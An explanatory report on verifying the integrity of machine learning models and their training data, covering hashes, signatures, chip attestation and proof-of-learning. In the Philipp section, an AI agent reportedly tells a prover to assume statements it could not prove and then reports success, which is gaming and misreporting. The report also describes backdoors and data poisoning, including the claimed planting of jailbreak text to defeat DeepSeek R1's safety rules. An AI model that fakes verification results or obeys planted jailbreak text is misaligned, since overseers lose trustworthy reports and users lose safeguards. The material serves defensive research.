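# Proving that a machine learning model and its training data kept their integrity

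## What it means to prove that a model and its data kept their integrity

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to examples. Somebody who downloads a model sees the weights but usually not the examples, and somebody who sends questions to a model over the internet sees neither. The trainer is the person or organisation that trains the model and makes claims about it. The model has integrity if its data, weights and computations are what the trainer declares, with no unauthorised or accidental change. Cryptographers, security engineers and logicians have each found ways to prove parts of this.

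The term "integrity" comes from information security, where it is one of three goals, along with confidentiality and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply all three to AI. Confidentiality means that nobody steals the weights or the training data. Availability means that the service keeps running. Integrity means that AI systems are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". They think integrity gets the least attention. Outages cost companies revenue, and the research institute RAND has published a plan for protecting weights from theft, but according to the report, nobody has written a comparable framework for preventing tampering. Their definition is about attackers. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also counts unintended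 changes, which makes sense because a failing disk can damage a weights file as badly as an attacker can.

### A spam filter with four training records

Suppose a spam filter uses two numbers for each incoming message: how many links it contains and how many times the recipient has written to the sender before. Its training data consist of four records.

| Record | Links | Earlier messages to the sender | Label |
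|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | spam (+1) |
| B | 3 | 1 | spam (+1) |
| C | 0 | 4 | wanted (−1) |
| D | 1 | 3 | wanted (−1) |

The filter computes a score, w₁ × links + w₂ × earlier messages + b, and marks the message as spam if the score is above zero. Training finds w₁, w₂ and b. It starts with all three at zero, so every score is also zero, and measures the error on a record as half the squared difference between score and label. The gradient is the list of slopes of that error, one for each weight, and a small step against the gradient reduces the error. Here the step is the average of label times input, which is (4 + 3 − 0 − 1)/4 = 1.5 for links, (0 + 1 − 4 − 3)/4 = −1.5 for earlier messages, and 0 for b. Multiplying the step by a learning rate of 0.1 gives w₁ = 0.15, w₂ = −0.15 and b = 0. The filter now marks a message as spam if it has more links than the number of messages the recipient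 has sent to its author. This classifies all four records correctly. A new message with three links, from someone to whom the recipient has written twice, scores 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 and is marked as spam.

A large neural network trains in much the same way, but with billions of weights or more and many steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient on a batch, which is a small portion of the data, and updates the weights. A random seed, the number from which a program derives all its pseudo-random choices, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. From time to time the trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A trainer who wants others to be able to check the run also keeps a training record, which holds the data order, settings, seeds and checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne consider storing far more, including the gradients and the weights before and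 after every step, but concede that this would create a major storage bottleneck. Two runs with the same seed can still end with slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition and parallel chips do not always add in the same order.

### From dataset to answer

Training data can first change when the records are created. Whoever labels the messages can click the wrong button, and whoever sends them chooses what they contain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary inserts or modifies training examples. In some variants, the attacker controls only the content of the examples, not their labels. The data can change again when it is prepared for training. A script that sorts one column of the table but not the others will attach labels to the wrong messages without any error message. Urban (2024), in *Formal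 Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, warns of "insidious silent bugs" at this stage.

The training program uses libraries that other people wrote, and NIST lists even the random number generator among the parts an attacker might rewrite. A randomly flipped bit in memory can do similar damage. Once the weights are on disk, somebody can edit them. Crude edits, such as setting many weights to zero, leave obvious traces according to Banerjee and Aarne, who worry more about a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with its weights. An engineer can also swap models by accident, by deploying an old checkpoint. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that a company offering a model only over the internet can answer from a different one that costs less to run,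 and that customers may find the difference hard to notice. Someone on the network between the company and the customer could also alter the customer's input or the model's output.

A backdoor is an alteration that is hard to detect because the behaviour it adds appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. Suppose the spam filter had a third input, which is 1 if the message contains some odd string of characters and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −10. Any message with few enough links and the right string would then go to the inbox, while all other mail would be classified as before. An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing weights or code, or by poisoning the data. In image recognition, the trigger may be a small square of white pixels, an example NIST gives. Banerjee and Aarne report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator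 put malicious text into public code repositories that were used to train the language model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. An attacker may need very little material for this, since a few hundred documents were enough in one experiment they cite.

### Four different claims

A trainer who promises that nothing has gone wrong with a model may mean that the files are byte-for-byte unchanged, that the declared computation ran on the declared data, that no small set of training examples could have changed a given prediction, or that the model behaves as specified. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

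Suppose the trainer publishes the four records above and a weights file containing −0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. Every user receives exact copies of both files, so they pass any comparison with the originals. But one training step on the four records gives 0.15, −0.15 and 0. Changing the label of record A to "wanted" before that step would give the published weights. The files are therefore intact, even though the declared computation did not produce the weights.

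If the trainer declares the dataset with the changed label and runs the step faithfully, the computation is what the trainer says it is. But that single changed record is enough to change the prediction for the message with three links, which scores −0.15 − 0.30 − 0.05 = −0.50 and arrives in the inbox.

Each record has less influence in a larger training set. Suppose the set has 100 correctly labelled records of each of the four types, and neither input ever exceeds 4. The weights are the same as before. For the message with three links and two earlier messages, each training record adds label × (3 × links + 2 × earlier messages + 1) to a total whose sign decides the verdict. Each record of type A contributes 13, B 12, C −9 and D −10, so the total is 600. One replacement can lower the total by at most 34, by swapping a record that contributes 13 for one that contributes −21. After 17 replacements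 the total is still at least 600 − 578 = 22, so an attacker who replaces 17 or fewer of the 400 records cannot get this message out of the spam folder. This argument is a small example of a poisoning certificate, a proved bound on how many training examples can change without changing a given prediction.

The prediction may still be wrong. Suppose the filter has a specification, an exact statement of what it must satisfy, which says that it must never mark a message as spam if the recipient has written to the sender before. The recipient had written to this sender twice, so the filter violates its specification by marking this message as spam, and the certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so under attack.

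Good behaviour implies nothing about a model's history. Weights of 0, −1 and 0 satisfy the same specification for every possible message, regardless of who produced them or what data they used. Definitions of integrity in the literature often treat several of these claims as one. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) is more careful than most and distinguishes data integrity, the absence of unauthorised alteration, from system integrity, which a system has when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from manipulation.

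### Authentic data can be false

Some definitions of integrity are broader. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) defines it as a guarantee that data are "complete and correct" as well as free from tampering, and Banerjee and Aarne count high quality as part of the integrity of training data. The narrower sense, freedom from tampering, suits proofs better because a computer can compare two files but cannot determine from a table whether a message was really unwanted.

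It can still check many properties of the table, though. In *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, López, Labonne and Poletti translated a dataset of ten examples into a logical formula and tested its properties with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The dataset failed the requirement of at least 100 examples but met the requirement that all values lie between −1 and 1. They also wrote down a balance property, which requires each class to have at least m/(βl) examples, where m is the number of examples, l is the number of distinct labels and β is a tolerance that the user chooses. With β = 1, the spam data need at least 4/2 = 2 records of each class, which they have. Swapping the labels of A and C still leaves two records in each class, so the data pass the balance check even though half of the labels are now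 false.

A proof of integrity is even further from showing that a model is fair. Someone who has just started a job has not written to anyone, so the filter marks every message with a link as spam for them, and it does this only to people in that position. This can happen even if the records are genuine and the training run is faithful, because the four exchanges in the training data come from established correspondents and include no newcomers.

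### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

Most proofs about data start from a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) however long the file is. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, but for a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint as the first. This is an assumption about what attackers can compute, which cryptographers have tested hard but nobody has proved. A user who has the right hash from a trustworthy source can check a downloaded weights file in one pass, and schemes for signing datasets and models rely on this comparison. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to compare the models they serve with reference hashes at regular intervals. The method doesn't work during training, because the weights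 change at every step and there is no stable reference.

Checking one record against a hash of a whole dataset requires all the other records. A Merkle tree avoids this. Using a hash function H, the trainer hashes the four spam records A, B, C and D separately, then hashes the results in pairs, P = H(H(A), H(B)) and Q = H(H(C), H(D)), and computes the root R = H(P, Q). R fixes the entire dataset. To convince someone who has only R that record C belongs to the dataset, the trainer sends C, H(D) and P. The recipient computes H(C), hashes it together with H(D) to get Q, hashes P and Q together, and checks whether the result is R. To pass off a forged record, a cheat would have to find a second input with a matching hash. A careful implementation also puts one marker byte in front of records and a different one in front of inner nodes, since otherwise a cheat could present the pair H(A), H(B)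 as a record.

A membership proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each doubling of the dataset adds one level. A billion records fit into 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so the proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A list of every record's hash would take 32 gigabytes. The proof shows that the record is in the tree, but not that the training program ever read it.

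A Merkle root is one form of commitment, which is a value that the trainer publishes to fix data or weights from then on. Balan and colleagues name two properties of commitments. Binding means that the trainer cannot later open the commitment to something else, and hiding means that the published value reveals nothing about its contents. A bare hash does not hide short records. If each spam record has two inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 4, and one of two labels, there are only 50 possible records, so a reader can hash them all and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each record before hashing it and to disclose the string only when opening the commitment.

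### Three kinds of evidence

A formal proof is written in a logical language, and a computer checks every step. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is a popular choice for this. For the filter with weights 0.15, −0.15 and 0, one could prove in Lean that no message with at least as many earlier messages as links scores above zero. The theorem covers infinitely many messages and leaves no probability of error, provided that the checking program is sound and the axioms are acceptable. Readers can inspect the axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, for instance, reports a proof that relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. But the theorem about the filter applies to a mathematical description whose weights are real numbers. A computer cannot store 0.15 exactly in the usual binary format, so the filter that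 runs has slightly different weights, and somebody has to show separately that the difference is harmless.

In a cryptographic proof, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier checks that evidence with a small probability of error. A check devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds illustrates this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing the product in the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, at least half of all possible vectors r expose the error. After forty independent rounds, the probability of accepting a wrong C is below one in a trillion,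 and the verifier has done roughly a thirtieth of the multiplications needed to recompute the product. The largest probability with which a verifier would accept a false claim is called the soundness error. Rounding interferes with the exact comparison that the check requires, which is one reason people who build such proofs prefer whole-number arithmetic.

In Freivalds's check, the verifier sees all three matrices. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier of a statement and reveals nothing else. For example, a provider could prove that a committed filter gave a message a score above zero while keeping the weights secret. Balan and colleagues list three requirements for such a proof: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (in practice, except with a probability called the soundness error), and the exchange discloses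 only that the statement is true. A proof that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is strictly called an "argument", but Balan and colleagues use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. Much of the practical work consists of arguments, so its guarantees depend on hash functions staying hard to break or other problems staying hard to solve. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that chained such proofs from the raw dataset to the answer.

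A statistical test can also bound the filter's error rate. If the filter makes no mistakes on 300 messages drawn at random, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The test takes little effort and needs no access to the weights, but it assumes that future messages come from the same source as the sample. In Freivalds's check, the verifier draws the random vector after the prover has committed to an answer, so the bound holds however the prover tries to cheat. A statistical test lacks this protection, and a model with a backdoor triggered by a random 16-character string will pass a test on 300 ordinary messages, or on 300 million. NIST notes that most defences against attacks on machine learning are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and that the algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, which are the strongest kind.

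### Every proof is relative to a specification

Whoever writes down what a proof should establish can get it wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language made for verification, until an automatic prover had confirmed all 49,280 of the small statements that the method generates. For the component that sets up SSH connections, which are used to log in to remote machines, those statements covered only run-time errors such as reading outside an array. The agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every statement about the component was still true and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In the component for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, a routine was correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger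 ones, and only published test cases revealed the error.

Philipp also lists what the proofs assume. They cover the source code, but the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. They don't cover secrets that leak through timing. Early on, an agent that could not prove some of the statements told the prover to assume them and then reported success, until a human reviewer noticed. It therefore matters that readers can list the assumptions of a finished proof.

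Mistakes in specifications are common even for small programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 short programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. It judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them all. A few lines of English describe the right answer to each of those problems, and it is much harder to state precisely what a large language model should do. Even the spam filter's one-line specification is flawed, because a filter with the weights 0, −1 and 0 satisfies it by never marking anything as spam.

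## Hashes, signatures and secure chips: fixing what went into a model

Some of the largest image datasets used for training are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from those addresses. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that a stranger with a small budget could change part of such a dataset long after its publication, because the picture at an address can change while the list stays the same.

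### Buying part of a dataset

The attack exploits expired domain names. If a domain's owner stops paying to renew it, anyone can take it over, along with every image address under it. The new owner can then send any picture to the next person who downloads the dataset. The caption stays the same because it is part of the list.

In May and again in August 2022, Carlini and his co-authors looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar. The table gives their results for seven of the datasets.

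| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Minimum share for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

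An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be easier targets, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its makers took almost a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains expired during that time.

An attack like this only matters if people still download the datasets, so the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for images, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

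To test whether so few pictures make a difference, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of cases. A second experiment, which aimed to get a chosen picture classified as unsafe for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none. The only domain in CC-3M with both a new owner and new pictures belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

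### A hash for every picture

To detect altered pictures, Carlini and colleagues propose that whoever compiles the list should hash each picture when collecting it and publish the hash next to the address and caption. The download program then hashes whatever it receives and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. Because every picture has its own hash, the rest of the dataset remains usable when one picture has been altered.

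Maintainers had tried parts of this before. The LAION-5B team had published hashes of the addresses and captions, but these don't protect the images. FaceScrub and PubFig came with hashes of the images, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

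The check also rejects pictures that websites have changed for harmless reasons, which happens often. If a site compresses a photograph again, crops it or uploads a sharper version, the hash changes, even though a person may see no difference. The researchers compared an original 2018 copy of CC-3M with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. A download program that enforced the hashes would therefore keep a third of the original dataset and discard 1.8 million pictures that are still available.

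A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays the same when a picture changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but they don't provide the protection of an ordinary hash, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and his co-authors don't know of a way to allow small changes without losing that protection. Distributing the pictures themselves would work, if storage and copyright allowed it.

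Even with ordinary hashes, users have to trust the list. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could give different lists to different people. The researchers suggest a public log, like the one that records website certificates, so that users can check whether they all got the same list.

### Signing a model

An attacker who can replace a model's weights on a server can usually replace the hash on the download page too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The signer has a private key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a short value from the file. Anyone can check this value with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key.

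The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project for signing machine learning models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A language model usually comes as a folder containing several large files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list of the file names and their hashes. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. To check a copy, the user's program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest.

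Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example in which a user signs a small model from IBM's Granite family and then deletes its configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights are intact, because the signature covers a single list of the model's files. If the publisher signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid.

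Long-lived private keys are a weak point because a thief can copy them and an insider can misuse them. The project therefore recommends Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The signer logs in with an ordinary account and gets a short-lived certificate tied to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate also go into a public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, and a company that watches the log will notice if someone signs a model in its name without permission. The user has to tell the program which identity to expect, because a stranger can also produce a valid signature for a tampered model.

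Several large companies use the format in 2026. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*, and has started to sign "skills", folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. IBM began signing its Granite models with version 4.0. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to check them, using Sigstore for versions up to 4.2 and a conventional certificate from version 5.0 onwards, though IBM still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a Google prototype on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model during the upload, under the uploader's identity.

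Automatic signing is convenient, but it gives the hosting site a lot of power. Intruders who controlled the site could have it sign their files. A model that someone altered before the upload also gets a valid signature. In July 2026 intruders obtained internal credentials at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The source of the public key also matters. NVIDIA's instructions have users download the certificate from the same service as the model, which offers little protection if attackers take over that service. IBM publishes the fingerprints of its certificates on its website, where users can compare them.

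### Listing a model's ingredients

A signature on a weights file identifies the signer but doesn't record how the weights were produced. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for a standard that attaches a signed history to photographs and videos, has extended its scheme to machine learning. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed manifest that lists the "ingredients" of a model or dataset, each with an address and a hash. A model's ingredients can include its training data. The ingredients of a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a special purpose, are the base model and the additional data.

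Trainers can do the same for checkpoints, listing the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients of each one. A reader can then follow the chain backwards and find out, for example, that two popular models descend from the same checkpoint. For datasets, C2PA suggests separate hash lists for the training, test and evaluation portions, because an attacker can do damage by moving examples between portions or even by changing the examples' order. Anyone can also compare the lists to see whether a file from the test set appears in the training set, at least if the two copies are identical.

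But the list of ingredients is still only the signer's claim. The spam-filter trainer whose published weights did not come from the four declared records could still list those records as the only ingredient, and the hashes and signature would be valid. A C2PA manifest can also include better evidence in the form of an attestation, a statement signed by a chip about the software and inputs it ran.

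### AICert: a chip as witness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and Mithril Security, a startup, built AICert, a proof of concept for having the machine record what it does during the original training run. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that they didn't want to rely on repeating the training because a second run costs as much as the first and rarely gives exactly the same weights.

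AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. Software cannot directly overwrite the chip's registers. It can only send the chip a new hash, which the chip hashes with the register's old value before storing the result. If a register starts at 0 and receives the hashes a and b, it ends up holding H(H(0, a), b). Malicious software that starts later cannot remove the traces of what ran earlier, because it would need to find an input that returns the register to a harmless-looking value.

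Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the order of events:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a cloud server, from a fixed image that anyone can inspect. As each piece of software loads, beginning with the firmware, its hash goes into registers 0 to 13.
2. AICert downloads the base model and the other inputs and adds their hashes to register 14. The certificate of its own server goes into register 15.
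3. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
4. It hashes the finished weights and adds the hash to register 8.
5. It requests a "quote", a signed list of all the register values, and turns this into a certificate for the user.

The user first checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which a device has its own key pair and the manufacturer vouches for it with a certificate. The user then compares the startup values with those the public image should produce, and the other values with hashes of the declared inputs and the weights. If all the values match, the known software ran on the declared inputs and recorded these weights as its output. The dishonest spam-filter trainer could not get a signature that passes these checks for the correct records and the wrong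 weights, as long as the software and the chip work as intended.

The chip stores the hashes that AICert's software gives it but doesn't observe the training, so somebody has to check that software, as Mithril Security acknowledges. The proof of concept uses a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so users also have to trust Microsoft. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning. It identifies the base model by its hash but contains no evidence about how that model was trained.

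Aguirre and Millet add that AICert works only with data that are publicly available online, and that no third party had audited it. In August 2025, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still described AICert as under development and warned against using it in production. Aguirre and Millet also claim too much when they write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The certificate only identifies the data and code, and later in the same article they concede that the project does not yet detect poisoned datasets.

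More recent work aims at larger models. *PAL*M* (2026) uses processors and GPUs with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine, and ideally its operator, can neither read nor change. Large datasets don't fit into this area, and training reads them in random order. PAL*M therefore uses a multiset hash, a fingerprint of a collection that does not depend on the order of its items. One way to build it is to turn each record into a very large number and add up the numbers. Records can be added one at a time, in any order, but the total changes if one is missing or altered. PAL*M's attestations cover fine-tuning, chat sessions and quantization, which means storing weights with less precision to save memory. The verifier doesn't need to see confidential data or weights.

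### When the chip's key leaks

An attestation can be trusted only if the signing key stays inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to a server. They used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack also undermines Nvidia's protected GPUs, because their attestation relies on the processor's protected virtual machines. Two similar attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory.

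SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded with security advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company intends to issue mitigations. Other flaws are easier to repair because a company can correct them with an update. For example, a timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check the signature on microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor, so attackers could load malicious microcode.

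Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of secure hardware. A bank that rents a protected server mainly worries about other people getting at its data. A trainer who wants to prove something about a training run would gain from a forged certificate and may own the building where the servers are. With an extracted key, the trainer could sign a record of a run that never took place. This is harder on rented machines, since the trainer would need help from somebody at the cloud company. TEE.fail targets protected execution environments, which the first version of AICert did not use, but AICert's developers planned to move to Azure's protected GPUs next.

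### Poison that passes every check

Even if the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen a key, a hash protects data only after somebody computes it. Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on Wikipedia, that happens before then. Trainers normally use Wikipedia's official snapshots, which for English start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within half an hour, and edit it shortly before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it within minutes.

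The researchers estimated from records of past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They expect blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. A hash doesn't help against this attack because the official snapshot itself contains the malicious text. If Wikipedia held back each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, it would catch about 90% of the bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

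DeepSeek R1 supposedly learned text planted in public code repositories, which would be a real example of the same problem. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by two people who were involved, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks, texts that get language models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. In early 2025, a prompt that named Pliny got R1 to drop its restrictions, apparently while R1 had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository.

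This is weak evidence. They had not seen the training data, and they mention no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 could have learned Pliny's name and reputation from social media, or the prompt could have worked like any other jailbreak, by inviting the model to play a role. Trying the same prompt with an invented name would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test. In the post, the same sentence is also both the planted text and the user's prompt, so it is unclear what the model is supposed to have learned.

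Planted text can also reach a model through search. At around the same time, The Stack reported Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text placed on the internet months before. In that case the model found the text with its search tool while it was answering. Some observers called this poisoning too, although it does not involve the training data. Search cannot explain R1's behaviour if R1 really was offline, so the R1 story is plausible but unproven. The experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite is much better evidence that poisoning training data can work. In it, researchers used a few hundred documents to plant backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

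Suppose that the story about R1 is true and that DeepSeek had used every method in this section. It would have hashed the repository's files when it downloaded them, signed the list and trained on attested hardware. Every check would have passed, because the files were exactly what Pliny had published. Afterwards, though, a published Merkle root of its training files would have let DeepSeek prove that the repository was among them, and its engineers would have known which files to remove before training the next model.

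## Replaying a training run: proof-of-learning and how it was broken

A verifier who doesn't trust the trainer's chips can repeat the training and compare the weights, but repeating all of it takes as much computation as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check that takes less computation, in which the trainer keeps a training record and the verifier re-runs only selected segments. The check was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, because a thief would have the weights but no record. It was also meant to let someone who spreads a training job over many untrusted computers check the work of each one. Within five months, other researchers had forged records that passed the check.

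### The record and the replay

The record contains the weights at every k-th step, a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date. This stops anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have been first.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Most networks start from random numbers with a known distribution, so the verifier can use a statistical test to check whether the recorded weights fit it. In one experiment, weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky start.

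Next, the verifier loads a checkpoint W(t), trains for k steps on the recorded batches and obtains weights W′(t+k). The segment passes if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ,

where W(t+k) is the next checkpoint in the record, d is a distance and δ is the threshold. For the usual distance, the verifier squares the difference in each weight, adds up the squares and takes the root. In the spam filter, one step from zero gives 0.15, −0.15 and 0, while the dishonest trainer published −0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.05, so the distance is about 0.206. With a threshold of 0.01, the false record fails.

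To save work, the verifier replays only the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Jia and colleagues chose this rule to catch a thief who joins a short genuine training run to the stolen weights, which creates one very large weight change at the join. Checking the largest changes first finds the join at once, whereas replaying 200 random steps from a run of 78,000 has a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

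### Why honest runs disagree

The threshold cannot be zero, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Ordinary computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

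Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that GPU types differ in their number of computing units and their memory delays, so they add in different orders. With the right settings, the researchers could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same run on another type produced a different model.

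Training can magnify a tiny difference between two runs. For example, near the top of a hill in the error curve, the error for a single weight w might be −w²/2. The slope is −w, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 turns w into 1.1w. If two machines start with values of w that differ by 0.0000001, each step widens the gap by 10%, and after 170 steps it exceeds 1, provided the hill is wide enough. In a valley, where the error is w²/2, each step shrinks the gap by 10%. The error of a large network curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and every step adds new rounding differences.

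Jia and colleagues measured the effect on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. They expressed each replay error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 after replaying a single step. After replaying the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, it was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as a model trained independently. Settings that force the training software to use repeatable operations lowered this error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

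The verifier must therefore restart from recorded checkpoints often enough to keep the error small. The threshold δ must lie between the largest error from replaying honest training and the distance between unrelated models. One checkpoint per epoch was enough in these experiments. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so each checkpoint takes roughly 1 MB and 200 checkpoints take about 200 MB. Saving a checkpoint at every step would take about 84 GB.

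The verifier also needs the training data for the replayed segments. By the formula in the paper, replaying one step per epoch over 200 epochs reveals about 40% of the training images, because each epoch shuffles them into new batches.

### How the threshold failed

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training, but they did not prove it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed verification with less work than training, on two small image datasets and on ten categories of the larger ImageNet. Forging a record on the slowest of four GPUs took less time than honest training on the fastest.

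Their forgeries used training images with changes too small to see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who already knew the dataset could catch this by comparing hashes. But in an ownership dispute, the verifier may not know either side's data in advance, and the forgeries also worked with images that the real trainer had never used.

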